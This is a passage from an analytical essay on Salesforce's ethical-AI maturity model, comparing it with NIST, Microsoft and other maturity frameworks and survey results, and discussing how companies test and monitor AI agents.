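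Testing changes more, because the customer usually cannot inspect the language model's training data and so cannot run a bias assessment on them. The customer can still test the agent's behavior through red teaming and with messages from different groups of users. It can also check its own records, which the agent uses to answer questions. Baxter warned in the same interview that a model can invent facts just as readily when a customer's data are incomplete or out of date.

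Mitigation is different too, since the customer can rarely retrain the model. Instead, the customer can rewrite the agent's instructions, remove some of its tools or require a person to approve certain actions. The customer also has to check which of the supplier's protections are working. Salesforce's 2025 report promotes data masking, which hides personal details before they reach an outside model, but according to a footnote, this protection is switched off for agents.

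Launch thresholds still apply, but the customer has to choose them. *Guarding the Agentic Conversation* (Joseph, Venkit and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a Salesforce research team, gives a real example of this choice. The team built a guard that checks messages from outside agents, such as a shopper's AI assistant, before they reach a company's systems. It scores each message for 17 kinds of risk, then passes it, blocks it or holds it for a person, according to thresholds the company sets. The team compared the guard with a general-purpose language model doing the same job on 391 conversations. The guard caught 75% of violations and raised false alarms on about 2.3% of harmless messages, while the general-purpose model caught 79% and raised false alarms on about 33%.

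Most companies would accept that tradeoff, because staff who have to check a third of harmless messages will soon stop checking properly. But the guard still misses a quarter of violations, which may be acceptable for small refunds but probably isn't for bank transfers. These overall rates also wouldn't show a gap like the one between native and second-language writers. A customer that cares about such gaps has to measure them on its own traffic.

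Salesforce publishes model cards for the models it owns, so a customer using another company's model also needs that company's documents. The customer should document its own instructions, data and permissions, because neither supplier can describe them. It would help to follow Baxter's advice to company boards, which is to ask for a model card or impact assessment before the meeting, then discuss what the tests found and how staff responded.

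Monitoring matters even more now than in 2021, because an agent's behavior can change when the developer updates the underlying model, even if the customer changes nothing. Salesforce's product teams "may retest systems after updates", which leaves them some discretion. A customer would be safer with a fixed rule to repeat the launch tests after every change to the model, the instructions or the agent's permissions, and to switch the agent off if it no longer meets the threshold.

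## Who has used the model and how well it measures a company

Several researchers and one government agency cite Baxter's report, but they mostly point readers toward it and do not apply its four stages.

### Citations and retellings

The most prominent citation comes from NIST, where Baxter has been a visiting AI fellow. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance on finding and reducing harm from AI, and its online Playbook suggests ways to carry out each part. In the Playbook, NIST lists Baxter's report as one of seven references for Govern 4.1, on building a culture that puts safety first, and as one of 16 for Govern 4.2, on documenting the risks and effects of AI.

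NIST does not use her stages. Under Govern 4.1, for example, it suggests bringing legal, compliance and risk staff into a system's design from the outset, while Baxter's chart doesn't involve legal staff in design until the last stage. The listing is therefore not an official endorsement of her sequence. NIST is revising the framework and plans to update the Playbook afterwards, so the references may change.

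Other publications have described the model for general or business readers. In October 2021 Tableau, a data analysis company that Salesforce owns, republished a Forbes article by Baxter. In *Ethical AI*, Baxter (2021) called the model "effective in helping companies build an ethical AI practice" but named no company that it had helped. Salesforce had published the model only a month earlier, so few companies could have followed it by then. Baxter also moved staff education from the second stage to the first in this version, so she may not have thought the order very strict.

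Connor Wright summarized the report for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a nonprofit that teaches the public about AI ethics, in the month it came out. His summary is a readable introduction, but he is wrong to write that by the last stage the ethics team is "no longer a central hub but rather dispersed throughout the whole company". Baxter's hub-and-spoke team keeps its central group, and she doesn't prescribe that structure for every company. A company that followed Wright's version would break up the group responsible for its standards.

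Researchers have used the model mainly as background. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) cites Salesforce's announcement of the model twice, in a list of ways to govern AI and as a source on required staff training, but doesn't discuss the model's stages.

Their findings still bear on the order of Baxter's stages. In 2023 they interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science, eight of them at organizations with a board that reviews algorithms. Five of these boards, all in health care or finance, could stop a project, which is close to the power to block launches in Baxter's last stage. Only one of the 17 interviewees knew of any staff training in responsible AI at their organization, and that was still in development. So, as far as the interviewees knew, at least four organizations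 had a feature of the last stage without the company-wide education of the second.

The finance boards grew out of their organizations' existing risk management, so they had little need for a lone advocate. But every organization with a board also had a written policy, which fits Baxter's advice to agree on principles early. The sample is small and deliberately narrow, but it includes the kinds of organization that Baxter and Schlesinger didn't consult.

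Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024) say in *Evolving AI Risk Management* that Salesforce's and Microsoft's may be the best-known maturity models for AI ethics, but criticize both for assuming that companies follow a fixed path. They read Salesforce's model as requiring a company to write policies first and put them into practice later. One start-up told them it feared a poor rating because it had working ethics processes but no written company-wide policy.

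This criticism is only partly fair to Baxter. In her ad hoc stage, willing teams review products before the company has agreed on any principles, much as that start-up did. But the start-up would remain at that stage no matter how good its reviews were, because the next stage requires company-wide principles, a team and a training program.

### Placing Salesforce on the chart

Salesforce should be the easiest company to place in the model, since Baxter drew heavily on its experience. The World Economic Forum's 2022 case study and Salesforce's own publications describe enough of its practice to attempt a placement. The table leaves out the ad hoc stage, which Baxter's early work with product teams plainly satisfies. "Partly documented" means the public record shows some of what Baxter asks for, or shows it in only part of the company.

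| Stage | Mark in Baxter's chart | Status in 2022 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organized and repeatable | Executive buy-in | Documented | A company-wide ethics office with its own chief |
| | Agreed principles | Documented | Five AI principles that executives approved |
| | Team of diverse experts | Documented | Policy, accessibility and AI specialists in one team |
| | Company-wide education | Partly documented | Boot camp for new staff in technology, marketing and product jobs |
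| | Ethics reviews | Partly documented | A goal that ethics staff suggested to product teams |
| Managed and sustainable | Ethics from the start of development | Partly documented | Workshops before launch, with no count of the products covered |
| | Tools to assess and mitigate bias | Partly documented | Tests on diverse datasets and a model card generator |
| | Metrics and regular audits | Partly documented | Attendance counts and planning goals, but not effects on customers |
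| Optimized and innovative | Joint design with privacy, accessibility and legal staff | Partly documented | Accessibility and ethics specialists in one team |
| | Ethical debt in plans and budgets | No public evidence | Salesforce described its ethics "bugs" only later |
| | Poor metrics block a launch | No public evidence | Salesforce described blocking launches over such bugs only later |

Some of these judgments are debatable. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) praises the model card generator for making model cards practical, but the tool mainly helps teams report bias they have already measured. Salesforce's ban on facial recognition is a fixed rule about one use, so it doesn't count here as a launch threshold. The lack of a public record is weak evidence that Salesforce wasn't blocking launches in 2022, because it may have done so without announcing it.

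The model is hard to apply to Salesforce because the company shows characteristics of every stage at once, and Baxter gives no rule for combining them. If a company must have every characteristic of a stage to reach it, Salesforce was still in the ad hoc stage in 2022, because its training and reviews were only partly documented. That would put a company with a chief ethics officer and a company-wide office in the same stage as a company with a single concerned engineer. If partly showing one characteristic is enough, Salesforce had already reached the optimized and innovative stage.

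A points system gives yet another answer. If a documented mark earns one point and a partly documented mark earns half a point, Salesforce gets 4 points out of 5 for the organized and repeatable stage, 1.5 out of 3 for managed and sustainable, and 0.5 out of 3 for optimized and innovative. If half the points are enough to reach a stage, Salesforce was at the managed and sustainable stage. This seems the most sensible answer, but Salesforce has exactly half the points for that stage, so a stricter reading of any one mark in it would move the company down.

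A single label would be even less informative about a company whose units run themselves. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) describes an assessment at a global firm with more than 50 largely autonomous business units in different sectors. The firm wanted to know how much guidance should come from the center and how much each unit should adapt. To decide that, it needed to know which units were struggling and with what.

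### Models built for measurement

*Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) points out that the results of any such assessment depend on what the model covers and how it rates a company. Microsoft's model, by Vorvoreanu and colleagues, covers far more than Baxter's. It divides the work into 24 dimensions, such as leadership and culture, tools, and the timing of ethics work. Each dimension has five levels, from "latent" to "leading". A company must meet all the criteria of one level before it moves to the next, but it can be at different levels in different dimensions.

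To build the model, they first interviewed 47 specialists and practitioners about which practices seemed more or less mature, and drafted the dimensions from the answers. Then 56 experts inside Microsoft helped revise the draft and write the levels. Most of the participants therefore came from Microsoft, a very large company.

Vorvoreanu and colleagues advise against averaging the dimensions into an overall score. They argue that a top rating for tools doesn't have the same impact as one for leadership and culture, and that progress in one dimension often depends on another. They also want both senior leaders and team members to rate the company, and they treat disagreement between the two groups as a sign that something needs work. Microsoft now recommends the model for planning workshops, in which people from different business units choose a few dimensions, set a target level for each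 and list the steps to get there.

In the 2023 report, the Microsoft team writes that it found no maturity models specific to responsible AI, but the appendix lists Baxter's Salesforce model among related models. In the peer-reviewed version, *Towards a Responsible AI Organizational Maturity Model* (2025), the team calls its framework only "an initial step" towards a maturity model. This description is more modest than the 2023 report's title and probably more accurate.

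Dotan and colleagues do produce scores. They turned NIST's framework into 60 statements about what a company does, such as "We regularly evaluate and document bias and fairness issues related to our AI systems." The statements fall under nine topics, and a company in a hurry can score only the topics. An evaluator judges each topic as low, medium or high on three things: how much of it the company covers, how robust the work is (whether it is regular and properly funded, for example), and how widely the company seeks opinions inside and outside. Low counts as one point, medium as two and high as three. The total then becomes a score:

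| Total points | Score |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 3 |
| 8 | 4 |
| 9 | 5 |

Suppose the invented company with the chat filter is scoring the topic of measuring harm. It tests for bias and security but not privacy, so its coverage is medium. Trained staff run the tests on a regular schedule with enough funding, so robustness is high. Nobody has asked second-language writers what they think, so input is low. These ratings total six points, which gives a score of 3. The evaluator must also give evidence for the score, and the company learns more from that evidence than from the number.

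A company can average its scores in each of the framework's four parts: govern, map, measure and manage. High scores for governing and low scores everywhere else may be a sign of ethics washing, because the company has written policies that it isn't carrying out. Baxter's chart can't show this pattern as clearly. Averaging each part separately also means that a start-up with good tests but no written policy gets credit for the tests.

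The weak point is consistency between evaluators. Dotan and colleagues expect scores to vary widely under the current guidelines because people disagree about what counts as evidence, and they see some of this variation as unavoidable. It matters little when a team uses the scores to debate its own priorities, but All Tech Is Human's *Responsible AI Governance Maturity Model* (2024), a report on a follow-up event, also proposes the model for investors and buyers. An investor comparing two companies needs to know that both were scored by the same evaluator, or at least to the same standard.

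### What a thousand companies reported

In *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2025) applied a maturity model on a much larger scale. They surveyed senior executives in early 2024 at 1,000 organizations with annual revenue of at least about $500 million. They don't cite Baxter's model. Theirs gives each company two scores from 0 to 100. Organizational maturity covers areas such as governance, training and support from leaders. Operational maturity covers the measures a company applies to its AI systems, such as red teaming and reducing bias.

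| Level | Organizational maturity | Operational maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| Assessing | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| Determined | 25.0% | 40.6% |
| Managed | 63.4% | 6.0% |
| Optimized | 8.9% | 0.8% |

Almost three-quarters of the companies reached the top two levels for organization, but fewer than 7% did so for operations. No company reached the top level in both. Reuel and colleagues conclude that companies may look better prepared than they are. Dotan and colleagues report a similar pattern from 2022. That year, 76% of large companies reported ethics commitments, ethics staff or public advocacy, but only 9% said they documented their data and models, and 2% said they kept a log of incidents.

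Part of the gap in the survey comes from the scoring, however. A company earns 25, 50 or 75 points for partial progress on the organizational questions, but on the operational questions it earns 100 points for a measure that is fully in place and nothing for one it is still introducing. A company that is halfway through everything would therefore get a middling organizational score and an operational score of zero.

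The operational score also favors companies that recognize fewer risks, because it averages only the measures for risks that the executive considered relevant. A company that worries only about privacy and has all four listed privacy measures scores 100. A second company that has the same four measures but also recognizes a risk of bias, and has none of the four measures for it, scores 50. Reuel and colleagues found lower operational scores among companies that recognized more risks. They suggest that such companies face a harder job, but the scoring may explain some of the difference. Only 29% of the executives selected discrimination and fairness as a risk.

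The executives were also rating their own companies, and they had reasons to be generous. Boston Consulting Group had earlier found that many organizations overestimated their maturity in responsible AI, according to BizTechReports' *Many Large Organizations Are Overestimating Their Responsible AI Maturity*. The companies' true scores may therefore be lower than those in the survey. The answers are also nearly three years old, and many companies have since begun to use AI agents.

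### Procedures and harm

All these models mostly record what a company does about harm and reveal little about how much harm its products cause. The chat company could raise its score for measuring harm to a perfect 5 by adding privacy tests and consulting second-language writers, even if its filter still wrongly hid their messages far more often than native writers' messages.

Dotan and colleagues accept that their model has this weakness and that companies could exploit it for ethics washing. They chose to rate procedures anyway, partly because NIST does so and partly because fairness means different things in different settings. They add that companies can also manipulate direct measures of harm. These are good reasons not to impose one fairness metric on every company, but a company could still choose its own metric, explain the choice and publish the result every year. An outsider would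 learn more from that than from another policy document.

Hadley and colleagues found that even organizations with working review boards struggled to measure success. Some counted reviews and approvals, and one interviewee in finance pointed to the lack of public failures, but none could name a clear threshold for success. Several people worried about the consequences for staff, since a team is easier to cut when it can't show what it has prevented.

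Baxter advises companies to monitor products after release, which could give them evidence about harm. But she doesn't say which results a company needs to reach a stage, so a company could qualify by choosing metrics and holding audits, whatever the audits found.

The best defense of her model is that a new team can use it. It fits 14 marks on one page, while Microsoft's has 24 dimensions with five levels each. A lone ethicist who spends the first three months filling in a questionnaire will have little time to review products. Dotan and colleagues themselves say that maturity models are useful partly because they are simple. Ease of use is a good reason to plan with Baxter's chart but a poor reason to judge a company by it, particularly as the nine-topic version of Dotan's questionnaire is also short and at least asks for evidence.

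No published study seems to have tested whether companies that follow Baxter's stages cause less harm. Such a study would be hard to do well. Counting reported incidents would make careful companies look worse, because they search for problems and log them, and a large company with hundreds of AI products will have more incidents than a small one with two. A fairer test would have outsiders run the same checks on similar products from companies at different stages, then follow what happened to the people who used them. Until someone does this, a customer or regulator who hears that a company is at the "optimized and innovative" stage should ask to see results for the specific product.
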